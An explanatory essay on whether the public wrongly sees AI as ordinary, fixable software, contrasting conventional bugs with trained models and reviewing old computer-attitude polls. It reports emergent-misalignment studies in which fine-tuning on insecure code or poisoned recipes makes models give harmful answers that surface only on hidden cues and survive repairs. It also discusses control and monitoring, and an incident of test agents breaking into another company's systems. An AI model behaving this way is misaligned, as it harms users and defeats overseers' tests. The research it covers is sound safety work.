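# Public beliefs that AI is ordinary software, and their effect on attitudes to AI risk

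## How ordinary software and trained AI differ, and the claim about public opinion

The software view of artificial intelligence (AI) is the belief that programmers wrote an AI system as a set of rules, and that people can inspect, repair and control it like any other program. This view is fairly accurate for a payroll system or a pocket calculator, but not for ChatGPT and its competitors, which get most of their behaviour from training on data. Many people who write about AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, think the public has missed this difference and therefore underrates the danger. Their claim about what the public believes is much harder to check than their claim about how the systems work.

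### A rule, a bug and a patch

A conventional program begins as source code, which is a set of instructions that a person writes in a programming language and a computer carries out exactly. In early 2012, for example, Windows Azure, Microsoft's service for renting out computing power, used a program that made a digital certificate whenever a customer started a new virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs on one of Microsoft's servers). The certificate allowed passwords and keys to be sent to the machine in encrypted form. It had to last a year, so the program set its expiry date by taking the current date and adding one to the year.

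That rule works on every day except 29 February. On 29 February 2012 it gave 29 February 2013, which does not exist. According to Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th 2012*, the certificate failed and the helper program quit. Other rules, each sensible on its own, then made matters worse. The server waited 25 minutes for a signal from the helper, restarted the virtual machine and waited again. After three failures the system classed the server as broken hardware and moved its virtual machines to a healthy server, where the same thing happened.

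This is a bug, a fault in a program that makes it do something its makers did not intend. The trouble began at 4:00 p.m. Pacific time on 28 February, which was midnight in Greenwich. Alarms reached the staff at 5:15, and by 6:38 the developers had found the faulty calculation. At 6:55 the company stopped customers worldwide from starting or changing applications, which it had never done before. A patch, which is a change to a program that removes a known bug, was ready at 11:20 that night. Engineers tested it until 1:50 a.m., tried it on one live cluster of servers, and then sent it to the rest. By 5:23 a.m. most customers could start and change applications again.

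Seven clusters fared worse because they had just started an unrelated upgrade when the bug struck. Engineers hurriedly sent them a repair package with a networking component that did not match the other parts. This disconnected every virtual machine in those clusters from the network, including the healthy ones. But the cause of this fault could also be identified, and a corrected package had the clusters largely working by eight.

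Outsiders can trace a fault in the same way if they have the source code. On 31 December 2008 some models of Microsoft's Zune music player froze for a day. *Debugging the Zune Blackout*, from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, goes through the few lines of code responsible. The code worked out the current year by starting with the number of days since the beginning of 1980 and subtracting a year's worth at a time, for as long as more than 365 remained. In a leap year it subtracted 366, but only if more than 366 remained. On the last day of 2008 exactly 366 remained, so the loop kept running without subtracting anything until the date changed. Anyone can work through these steps by hand and predict, as the article did, that an unpatched Zune would freeze again on the last day of 2012.

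### From a list of names to an answer

A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, also starts from code, which may be one reason people mistake it for ordinary software. *microgpt* (2026), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a single 200-line file containing the whole procedure for training a small language model and then running it.

*MicroGPT Demystifying LLMs* describes a model trained on a list of about 32,000 names. Given the letters of a name so far, the model assigns a probability to each of 27 symbols that might come next, which are the 26 letters and a marker for the boundary between names. It calculates these probabilities using 4,192 adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, so the model's predictions are useless at first.

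In each training step, the program takes a name, compares the model's forecast at each position with the actual next letter, and combines the mismatches into one error figure. It then calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each of the 4,192 weights would have reduced the error, adjusts them all accordingly, and repeats the process with another name. *microgpt* (2026), The Daily Compress' summary of Karpathy's guide, reports that the error falls from about 3.3 to about 2.37 after 1,000 such steps. The scale is logarithmic. An error of 3.3 is equivalent to guessing at random among 27 symbols, with a chance of roughly 4 per cent for each, while 2.37 means that the model typically gives the right symbol a probability of about 9 per cent. That is enough for the program to produce plausible invented names such as "karia" when it draws one letter after another from the model's forecasts.

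None of the 200 lines of code contains a rule about vowels or about names ending in "a". The same code, trained on a list of towns, will produce invented town names. Only the weights will differ, and nobody typed those. A procedure adjusted them automatically on data, and the program's behaviour comes from them, which is what makes it a trained model. If somebody objected to the name "karia", there would be no faulty line to correct, because the 4,192 weights together made that name likely.

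Commercial models are trained on the same principle, but at a larger scale and in more stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science for policymakers, describes a first round of training on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then train the model further on selected material and reward the outputs that people prefer. Finally, they build ordinary software around it, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful content. In these terms, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is the system that contains it.

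All that surrounding software has source code and ordinary bugs. The report can therefore call general-purpose AI systems "software programmes" and later contrast deep learning with hand-written instructions without contradicting itself. "AI is software" is a fair description of what runs on the computer, but it misleads people who take it to explain where the behaviour comes from.

Researchers can see only parts of what happens inside a trained model between a question and its answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports what the company's researchers found when they studied one of its Claude models with tools that pick out patterns of internal activity. They asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. Activity representing Dallas being in Texas came first, followed by activity representing Austin being the capital of Texas. When the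 researchers replaced the Texas pattern with a California one, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model was using the intermediate step, which nobody had programmed.

When Claude added 36 and 59, one path through the model estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, and the two results combined to give 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

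These findings come from a company studying its own product, though the company is frank about their limits. Anthropic writes that its developers do not understand how models do most of what they do. The method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. A person needs a few hours to interpret the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. By comparison, Microsoft's developers found the faulty date rule 83 minutes after the first alarm.

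### Three beliefs in one

A mental model is a person's working picture of how something operates, which they use to predict what it will do. It need not be correct to be useful. Someone who turns a thermostat to maximum to warm a cold room faster is treating it like a tap, and the room gets warm anyway. The software view is a mental model of AI, and it contains three beliefs that are easy to run together:

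- People wrote the system's behaviour as rules (the written-rules belief).
- Engineers can find a fault and fix it for good (the repair belief).
- People can always stop the system (the off-switch belief).

A person need not hold all three beliefs. For example, a person writes every line of a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, but cannot stop it once it has spread. Someone who thinks of AI as similar to a worm holds the written-rules belief but does not believe that AI can always be switched off.

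People may also doubt that ordinary software can be fixed. A reader who commented under the Princeton CITP article recalled a fault in the built-in instructions of an early Motorola maths chip. Motorola said it did not understand the code because a consultant had written it and left, and the consultant, when asked, did not understand it either. This is only an anecdote, but it shows that such doubt can be coherent. The article itself takes a milder position, predicting that Microsoft will patch the Zune in good time but adding that experienced engineers assume any large program contains errors. Fixing one bug is different from fixing all of them, and a survey question about whether experts can "fix" AI might measure confidence in either.

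A person can also know that nobody wrote Claude's behaviour and still not worry, because the model runs in data centres that can be switched off. The Azure outage gives this view some support, since stopping a system does not require understanding it. Microsoft shut off part of the service 17 minutes after it found the bug and more than four hours before it had a fix. Whether people could stop a very capable AI system that worked against them is a separate question, and knowing what weights are does not answer it. Someone else might accept that chatbots learn from data rather than follow written rules, and still conclude that a bit more training will fix whatever is wrong with them.

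If a respondent tells a pollster that chatbots follow rules from their programmers, that answer doesn't show what the respondent thinks about repairing chatbots or shutting them down.

### The claim as a chain

In essays on AI safety the claim about the public tends to arrive in one breath. Taken apart, it has three links:

1. Many people hold the beliefs that make up the software view.
2. They infer from those beliefs that people can manage AI.
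3. They therefore worry less than they otherwise would.

Worry about AI here means worry about loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, and about catastrophic risk, the chance of society-wide harm or human extinction. It excludes worry about jobs or fake videos, because a person can worry a lot about those while being sure that AI systems will do what their programmers tell them to do.

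Finding out how many people hold these beliefs requires a poll with a representative sample and separate questions about rules, repair and shutdown. Pollsters have asked some of these questions. The answer is not obvious in advance, because the press has reported how trained AI differs from ordinary software, but press coverage does not show how many readers took this in. In May 2024, for example, Deccan Herald's *AI's black boxes just got a little less mysterious* reported that engineers do not program chatbots line by line, which makes it hard to fix problems by finding specific bugs in the code.

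Polls are much weaker evidence about the inference. A questionnaire can record that a respondent thinks programmers wrote the rules and also thinks AI is manageable, but not whether the first belief led to the second. Interviews are better evidence because people who talk at length give their reasons, and an interviewer can ask what they mean by "control". However, a few dozen interviews cannot establish how common a line of reasoning is.

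Seeing AI as ordinary software could also make people more worried about it. Most people's experience of software includes crashes and stolen passwords. Someone who sees AI as another program may expect it to fail as programs do, but with more at stake, or may fear whoever gets to write the rules. The claim depends on the software view being reassuring, which requires evidence beyond the fact that the view is mistaken.

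The claim that seeing AI as ordinary software makes people worry less about it is a causal claim, and a poll showing that the two go together would not establish it. Age, schooling or daily use of chatbots might account for both. The causation might also run the other way, since a person who feels sure that nothing will ever outsmart humanity has little reason to question a reassuring picture of AI. A framing experiment addresses these problems by randomly assigning people to read different descriptions of the same system, perhaps as a written program or as a trained model, and then asking everyone the same questions about risk. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the descriptions caused the difference. It is doubtful, though, whether reading a short description affects people the way a long-held belief does, or whether the effect lasts even a week.

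Company statements may be one source of the belief that AI is ordinary software. In 2012, Microsoft told its customers that a specific software bug had caused an Azure outage, and explained how its developers had found and fixed it. That explanation was accurate, because the fault was in a date rule. If an AI company explains a chatbot's misbehaviour in the same terms, its customers get the software view from the people who should know best. Such a statement shows what the company told its customers, but it takes a poll to find out whether they believed it.

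## Where the comparison with software bugs holds and where it fails

Boyd Kane argues in *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* (2025) that people misjudge AI because they apply true lessons about ordinary software to it. They learned from forty years of warnings by the software industry that bugs can cause disasters, and they also learned that engineers can fix bugs, even if it takes a lot of time and money. So when ChatGPT misbehaves, a sensible manager wonders why someone doesn't find the mistake in the code and fix it. Kane thinks this question is reasonable for anyone used to ordinary software, but that its assumptions are wrong for a trained model.

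The essay lists five beliefs that Kane takes to be true of ordinary software and false of modern AI:

- Faults come from mistakes in the code.
- Careful reading of the code will find them.
- A fixed bug stays fixed.
- The same input always gives the same output.
- Engineers can build software to a specification agreed in advance.

Kane offers little evidence that the public holds these beliefs, only a remark that Kane would be surprised if most people knew how differently AI is built from ordinary software. One reader replied that most people they knew had almost no idea how computing works, in which case they would have no beliefs about bugs to misapply to AI. Another commenter thought a vague but strong conviction that humans will always control the planet mattered more. But the five beliefs are also claims about how machines behave, and technical research provides firmer evidence about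 that.

### Where a fault comes from

Conventional programs mostly fail because of mistakes in their code, as Microsoft's date rule and the Zune did, but there are exceptions. In a buffer overflow, an input that is too long for its space in memory overwrites whatever is next to it. The code allows this, but only certain inputs trigger it. A cosmic ray can flip a stored 1 to a 0 without anyone having made a mistake.

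Kane attributes bad behaviour in trained models to the combined effect of large parts of the training text, rather than to any single bad item. The best-studied example is emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against the intentions of its developers or users. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Betley and others discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned a model, which means they trained a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. In these examples, an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and gave no warning. Afterwards the model also praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

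The training program had no bug. It adjusted the weights to fit the examples, as intended. The examples were flawed because they contained insecure code, but they included none of the behaviour that later caused alarm. An engineer who read every example would have found no hint of that behaviour.

Researchers disagree about why this happens. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow fine-tuning damages the internal structures that keep the model aligned. Another account holds that the model had already learned something like a villainous character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning makes the model act on it. As *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out, these accounts rest on different combinations of data, models and training methods, so nobody can yet test them against one another. By contrast, Microsoft's engineers settled the cause of the leap-day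 failure once they found the date rule.

People can sometimes trace a trained model's failure to one cause. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give an example in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Epic, a medical software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs recorded whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly predicting the disease from the treatment. Investigators could go through that model's list of named inputs, but for a chatbot they would have only the huge amount of text it was trained on.

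### Reading the code, the data and the weights

Someone with the source code, the skill and a reason to look can find bugs in conventional software by reading it. Reading does not find every bug in a large program, so engineers also use tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs and check for crashes. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan note that automated tools have for years found security holes on a scale no human reader could match.

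With a trained model there are two things an investigator might read in place of code: the training data and the weights.

Kane's example of training data is FineWeb, a popular dataset of 15 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models divide text into. At roughly three quarters of a word per token, that is 11.25 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 85,600 years to finish. Ten thousand people reading at that speed for eight hours every day would need just under 26 years.

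The sum shows that nobody has read everything a model was trained on, but people might still be able to trace a fault, because a computer can score every document without a person reading any of them. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Then they asked it 44 questions, ten times each, and had a second model score the answers from 0 to 9. About 45 per cent of the answers scored below 3, which they counted as misaligned.

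To find out which training examples had caused the misaligned behaviour, the researchers estimated each example's influence, meaning how much the behaviour would change if that example counted for slightly more or less in training. The simplest version of the method compares the small weight adjustments that would make the bad answers more likely with those that training on the example would produce. If both are in the same direction, the example pushed the model towards bad answers. A slower version also accounts for how counting the example more or less would affect training on all the others.

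These scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them by removing examples and retraining, with 12 runs for each selection. Removing a random fifth of the data barely changed the result. Removing the fifth with the highest scores cut misalignment from 45 to about 40 per cent, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55 per cent. Training on only 5 per cent of the examples gave a misalignment rate of up to 60 per cent with one selection and 20 per cent with another.

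Kane therefore goes too far in calling it basically impossible to work out which data caused a model to misbehave. But the faults that Paulo and colleagues traced are very unlike a bug. Correcting one date rule fixed Microsoft's failure completely, whereas removing the 1,180 most harmful examples left most of the misalignment in place. The examples that mattered most also differed between models. And the test was an easy one for the method, since all 5,900 examples were bad advice. Paulo and colleagues cite work by Xiao and Aranguri in which filtering more realistic datasets reduced misalignment, so the approach may have practical uses. Applying it to the trillions of words in a model's first round of training would be far harder.

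A human reader might also judge training examples by the wrong feature, such as how harmful they sound. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports large drops in misalignment when researchers kept the content of the harmful examples and changed only their format, turning requests for advice into coding tasks or the reverse. That reader would have rated both versions the same.

The weights are harder to read than the text, although Anthropic's work on the Dallas question found a reasoning step that nobody had programmed. Other researchers have looked for misalignment in the same way. They compare a model's internal activity before and after harmful fine-tuning, or on good and bad answers, and treat the average difference as a "direction" that represents misalignment. Subtracting that direction while the model runs should make it behave better.

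If different kinds of bad training produced the same direction, subtracting that direction would come close to a patch that works everywhere. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* tested this idea on two copies of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct that differed only in their last round of training, which used insecure code for one and bad medical advice for the other. Subtracting the medical model's own direction made it less misaligned, but subtracting the insecure-code model's direction made it more misaligned.

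*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a set of test questions, recorded before harmful fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. Such predictions are useful for deciding where to test, but they do not show which weights to change.

### Why a fix may not hold

Kane claims that a fixed bug in ordinary software will not come back, and adds in a footnote that this assumes the programmers write tests to stop it returning. In the Hacker News discussion of *Why your boss isn't worried about AI*, programmers disagreed about whether software improves with age. An engineer who works on factory machines backed Kane. When a 30-year-old machine stops, this engineer looks for a worn switch or a crushed cable, because the code has worked for decades. Others suspected that old programs seem reliable only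 because people threw the bad ones away. One pointed out that a crude workaround can improve the product while making the code worse. These are anecdotes, but they come from people who fix software for a living, and together they make ordinary bugs seem harder to control than the essay suggests.

An engineer who corrects a date rule can test the program on all 366 calendar dates. A chatbot has far too many possible inputs for that. There are 10^200 ways to string together fifty words from a vocabulary of 10,000, and although most of them are gibberish, the rest are still too many to test, so the developer tests a sample.

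Suppose a developer retrains a model to remove a fault, tests it on 10,000 random prompts of the kind users send, and sees no failures. If the model failed on 3 in 10,000 of all such prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in the test would be 0.9997^10,000, or about 5 per cent. A higher failure rate would make a clean test even less likely, so 3 in 10,000 is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures.

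The true failure rate may be much lower than the upper bound, or even zero, but the test can't establish that. To bring the upper bound down to one failure in a billion uses, the developer would need about three billion prompts without a failure. The same arithmetic applies to a payroll program tested with random inputs, but an engineer can also read the program's rule and see what it does in cases that nobody tried.

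The bound also depends on the test prompts being a fair sample of what people will type. An experiment by Dubiński and colleagues shows how badly an unrepresentative sample can mislead. They wrote 6,000 recipes, half for fish dishes and half for other food, and put a poisonous ingredient in every fish recipe. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on sets of these recipes in which a fifth were poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to "How do I make a quick buck?", but 4.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry. It gave harmless suggestions to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

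If one prompt in 100,000 mentioned a fishing trip, and the model failed on 8.7 per cent of those prompts and no others, a test of 10,000 random prompts would show no failures more than 99 times out of 100. A billion uses would include about 870 failures.

Dubiński and colleagues went on to test three repairs that other researchers had proposed:

- **Dilution.** They mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when nine tenths of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When they told it to write its answers in the form of a piece of Python code, the rate was 25 per cent.
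- **Retraining.** They trained on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 good examples, which is roughly what a company would do to correct a fault found late. The models could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt contained some reminder of code.
- **Inoculation.** They added a line to the training prompts that made the bad behaviour sound acceptable, so that the model would not learn it as a general habit. Similar lines then set off the misalignment, including lines with the opposite meaning.

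A developer who ran only the standard questions would have recorded all three repairs as successful. Dubiński and colleagues call their experiments small-scale and artificial. They think the repairs are still worthwhile, because they often removed misalignment when no cue was present and made it less frequent when there was one. Inoculation worked better when the training examples came from the model itself or included written-out reasoning, but it never worked completely.

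Some researchers are more hopeful. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues titled an August 2026 paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Reliably reducing a known failure would be an achievement, and Kane's essay makes too little allowance for it. But reducing a failure is a weaker result than removing it, and anyone judging such a method would want to see it tested on prompts that resemble the data that caused the failure.

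It can even be hard to agree on how large an AI failure is. Anyone can see that a Zune has frozen, but a judge has to decide whether a model's answer is misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which the measured rate of misalignment shifted substantially when researchers gave identical answers to different judges or changed the pass mark. The measure may also fail to distinguish a model that has become malicious from one that has become worse at answering questions. However, Paulo and colleagues compared two judges, whose scores agreed closely, and they got the same broad results with other pass marks.

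### The same question twice

A calculator that gave two answers to the same sum would be broken, but chatbots often give different answers to the same question, largely by design. Given the same text, the same weights produce the same probabilities for what comes next, apart from tiny rounding differences. The program then picks what comes next at random, according to those probabilities, much as the small model in Karpathy's guide picks letters to make up a name. Companies choose this method because it makes the answers less mechanical.

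An engineer can switch off the random draw, or fix the starting point of the random number generator so that the draws repeat. Programmers test many conventional programs that use random numbers in the same way. Even with these controls, a commercial chatbot's output may vary a little, because its chips round off their sums and may add the same numbers in a different order when more users are online. For example, a machine that keeps only three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Such a difference usually does not matter, but if two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the chatbot picks, and everything after that word may be different.

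Randomness makes rare faults harder to catch. In the fish experiment, the model gave a misaligned answer to a question about a seafood dinner party with historical figures 1.4 per cent of the time. A tester would have to ask the question more than 200 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one such answer. Randomness also adds a source of error that is in neither the code nor the data. One Hacker News commenter observed that a well-trained model can still get a question wrong that it would usually get right, because of an unlucky draw.

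Engineers can remove most of the randomness, so the more important half of Kane's point is that a small change in the question, such as a missing capital letter or an added question mark, can cause a large change in the answer. Small changes can also break conventional programs, as when Microsoft's date rule worked on 28 February and failed on the 29th. But that failure followed from a rule that anyone could read, whereas nobody reading a list of fish recipes would predict that a bored holidaymaker with a fishing rod was at more risk than one in a car.

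### Building to order

In conventional software, a team can agree with its customer what the program should do, write the code and check the result. For critical systems, engineers sometimes also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. The proof covers every input, not just a sample. It doesn't show that the specification is right, though, and tests can be wrong too. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that anyone who has hired outside programmers knows how much of the work goes into saying exactly what is wanted.

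Kane accepts that developers can train a model to meet narrow, checkable requirements such as speaking English or writing code. But they cannot guarantee that it will never tell a user to commit a crime, or predict a new model's score on a particular exam before training it. A model may also turn out to have abilities that its developers did not ask for. Users have discovered, months after a release, that a model was good at GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a photograph was taken. This ability was harmless, but Kane sees no reason why the next hidden ability should be harmless too.

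Kane also exaggerates in saying that AI companies have basically one lever, marked "better". Companies train models to follow instructions and refuse certain requests, and much of that training works. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in it as a main defence, but they credit it with reducing harmful and biased output and making chatbots fit to sell. The accurate complaint is that developers can make a behaviour more or less common but cannot promise that it will never occur.

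The rule "Never tell the user to commit a crime" would be hard to turn into a specification even for a perfectly obedient machine. Narayanan and Kapoor take the example of phishing, in which criminals send fake emails to steal passwords. An attacker may ask a model to write one persuasive email. The email could be marketing or fraud depending on how the attacker uses it, which the model has no way to detect. Blocking all persuasive emails would stop many honest people from doing their jobs.

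### Whether to call it software

The five beliefs hold poorly for trained models, which may be a reason to stop calling AI software. *AI Is Not Software*, a 2024 essay by David Manheim for a general audience, proposes this. It compares a model to a wedding photograph. Software stores and edits the photograph, but if the picture is bad, people blame the photographer rather than look for a bug. A video meeting also runs on software, and it can go badly even when the program works.

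Manheim then describes how a training program "grows" a language model from data. There is no list of planned features to check the model against, so developers test it with exams made for people. If they don't like the results, they usually keep the original data and training program and either train the model a bit more or change its instructions.

Many readers who commented were not persuaded. One wrote that running a model literally means executing code. The weights are data, and programs have always combined code with data. A video game contains pictures, and nobody denies that it is software. A programmer could even copy all the weights into the program as fixed numbers. This critic thought Manheim should have called his essay "AI Is Not Code".

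Another commenter replied that weights are an unusual kind of data because people run them, unlike photographs. A third compared software in an AI to chemistry in a human body. Chemistry is always at work, and drugs can sometimes treat a problem, but chemistry is rarely the best explanation for why someone does something.

The two sides agree on how the systems work but disagree about which word will mislead people less. The critic made an argument that Manheim's essay does not address. In the critic's experience, people who think of AI as software have better discussions, because everybody knows that software can break or be misused. Once they stop thinking of it that way, they drift into the kind of philosophy students debate late at night. Kane has the opposite worry, that the software view makes people complacent. Both writers rely only on personal experience.

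One engineer in the same discussion cared less about the word than about how companies build AI into machines. In this engineer's account, ordinary code in a self-driving car checks what the model proposes, compares several models or sensors, and stops the car if something looks wrong, so the model does not have free control of the brakes. The model may fail at some known rate, as a motor does, and the designers add backups until the whole system is safe enough. Manheim answered that this constrains an AI without controlling it, and he doubted that companies were generally so careful.

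### Control from outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor work out the engineer's position in much more detail in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which treats AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of. Unlike the manager in Kane's essay, they do not think that anyone wrote the behaviour by hand. They say that machine learning spares programmers from devising the logic for each task, and they call attempts to make models refuse harmful requests extremely brittle, a weakness they expect to be permanent. Someone can therefore reject the first four of Kane's beliefs and still conclude, with good arguments, that people can manage AI.

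For their kind of control it hardly matters whether anyone understands the weights. They borrow from safety engineering and computer security:

- Permissions give a system access only to what it needs for its task. An assistant that sorts email has no reason to be able to make payments.
- A circuit breaker halts the system when some measure passes a set limit, and a fail-safe returns it to a harmless state.
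- Monitoring alerts a person when the system starts to behave unusually, so that nobody has to approve every single action.
- Designers can make actions reversible, which leaves time to notice a mistake.

All of this is ordinary code that engineers can read and repair. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that social media recommendation systems rely on trained models but may also need around a million lines of handwritten code. Other defences lie outside the product. The phishing email that the model could not recognise still has to get past a spam filter, a browser that blocks known fake websites and perhaps an employee who has had some training.

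Shutdown belongs on this list. A Hacker News commenter observed that an operator can stop any running program, whether or not it contains a language model, but that nobody can really "turn off" ChatGPT, any more than they can turn off Facebook. Managers, customers and perhaps courts would have to decide whether to stop a service that a company depends on and a great many people use every day.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They argue that harm comes when people put AI to use, which gives institutions many chances to step in. They want many of the limits on AI to lie outside the system, where it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Derek Thompson, a journalist who accepts much of what they say about jobs, objects that AI poses risks its own developers do not know about,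 and that these risks justify extraordinary action by governments. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that better-defended hospitals, power grids and laboratories would help wherever the danger came from, so on their view, not understanding the inside of a model is a reason to strengthen everything around it.

One weak point in the argument concerns testing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so a system that interpreted instructions in a dangerously literal way would fail early and never be given important work. The fish experiment shows how a system might pass the early tests and fail later, with no intention to deceive, because the new task happened to contain a cue that the old one lacked. Monitoring might still catch the failure, but the system's record of good behaviour would not have predicted it.

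Another weak point is the assumption that AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people who are themselves using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor believe this, and write that control is much more tractable if it is true. Someone who expects AI to be far more capable than such people will put less trust in permissions and monitoring, and facts about bugs or weights will not settle the disagreement. *AI is not normal technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor conclude too quickly from AI's gradual effects that it is a normal technology. AI's impact may well arrive gradually at first, it argues, and still differ in kind from that of earlier inventions.

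In September 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They admitted that they had paid too little attention to what can go wrong while a company is still developing and testing a model, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI would improve in fields such as hacking. They still think that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in, and that extra money will do more good if companies spend it on control than on making the models themselves better behaved. But they no longer say that companies can be relied on to provide control, and they say it will keep up with more capable agents only if people invest in it.

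## What people believed about computers before chatbots

Narayanan and Kapoor reasoned their way to confidence that AI can be controlled. Most people instead formed their ideas about computers from newspapers, toys and office machines, long before chatbots existed. In 1963, interviewers asked some 3,000 adults across the United States to respond to a list of statements about computers. Robert S. Lee, who worked at IBM, reported the results in *Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution* (1970).

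Lee used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of statements that the same people tend to accept or reject together. He found two groups, one describing computers as useful equipment for science and industry, and the other describing them as strange and rather frightening machines that could think as people do. *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, an Australian study from about a decade later, repeats the labels "beneficial tools of mankind" and "awesome thinking machines" for the two views.

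Lee found that whether people thought computers were useful was almost unrelated to whether they thought computers were uncanny, and many people could hold both views.

The second group combined a belief about what computers are with a feeling of unease, because people who accepted the belief tended to share the feeling. This correlation is what one would expect if picturing a computer as a mere machine is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that it is.

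C. Dianne Martin, a computer scientist, took up Lee's phrase in *The Myth of the Awesome Thinking Machine* (1993) and looked for the source of that image in press coverage. Newspapers in the 1940s had called the first electronic computers giant brains. Martin argued that this language gave readers, few of whom had seen a computer, an exaggerated idea of what the machines could do.

### What the early polls asked about

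In 1971, *Time* magazine and the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), an umbrella body for computing associations, surveyed about 1,000 adults nationwide by telephone. *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972), a short report on what was very probably the same survey, gives the main result in its title.

*Creative Computing*, an American magazine for computer enthusiasts, asked similar questions between February and July 1975. The 843 people who answered were not a national sample. The magazine's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) reports that 92 per cent of adult respondents agreed that a person cannot escape the influence of computers, almost the same share as in the AFIPS–Time survey. More than a third of respondents felt computers dehumanise society to some extent, and about a quarter thought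 they destroy more jobs than they create. Respondents were more optimistic about computers in most areas than people had been in 1971, but not about credit data banks.

The pollster Louis Harris found the same mixture of approval and worry nationally. *US weighs computers*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in 1980, reported that 60 per cent of Americans thought computers had improved the quality of life, slightly more than half saw them as a threat to privacy, and 80 per cent believed they made it easier to obtain confidential information improperly.

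Almost all of these worries are about what companies and governments might do with computers, not about people losing control of them. The Australian study is a partial exception, because its respondents were uneasy about the control computers could have over their lives, but this might refer either to a machine nobody can stop or to a tax office keeping detailed records on them. The early polls therefore show that people who found computers useful could still worry about them, but provide little evidence on whether believing that computers follow written rules made anyone worry less.

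In the 1975 survey, a quarter of the adults and 31 per cent of the young people thought computers were beyond the typical person's understanding. Creative Computing also complained that many people were wrong about whether machines or people cause computer mistakes.

### Only what we tell it to do

The idea that a computer does only what people program it to do is older than electronic computers. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions" to originate anything, and that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

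*No Ghost in the Machine*, an essay in The American Scholar arguing that computers cannot think, distinguishes two claims about what computers can do. The first is that a computer can do *only* what people know how to instruct it to do, and the second is that it can do *all* of it. The essay uses the second claim to explain why computers keep performing feats that look like thinking.

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, a proposed mechanical computer, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. The British mathematician Alan Turing treated her remark as an objection to machine intelligence in a 1950 paper, and answered that machines often surprised him. He also imagined a machine that learned from a teacher, and expected that the teacher would often know little about what was going on inside it.

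In 1960, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in the journal *Science* that machines that learn might act in ways their makers had not foreseen, and too fast for anyone to step in. Arthur Samuel of IBM replied in the same journal that a machine has no will of its own and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that people did not put in.

In his reply, Samuel concludes from the written-rules belief that people have nothing to fear. AI safety writers attribute this reasoning to the public, but Samuel was an expert who had written a famous program that learned to play draughts. The program judged a position by multiplying each feature of the board by a number and adding the results, and it adjusted those numbers as it played until it could beat him. Samuel had written the learning procedure but had not chosen the final numbers, so his program was a small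 trained model. His example shows that someone can know exactly how such a system works and still find the saying reassuring.

Others in computing thought the saying did harm. A 1977 article in Creative Computing called it "the stupid computer myth" and described it as more persistent than the idea that computers only do arithmetic, and more damaging because it limits how people think about computers.

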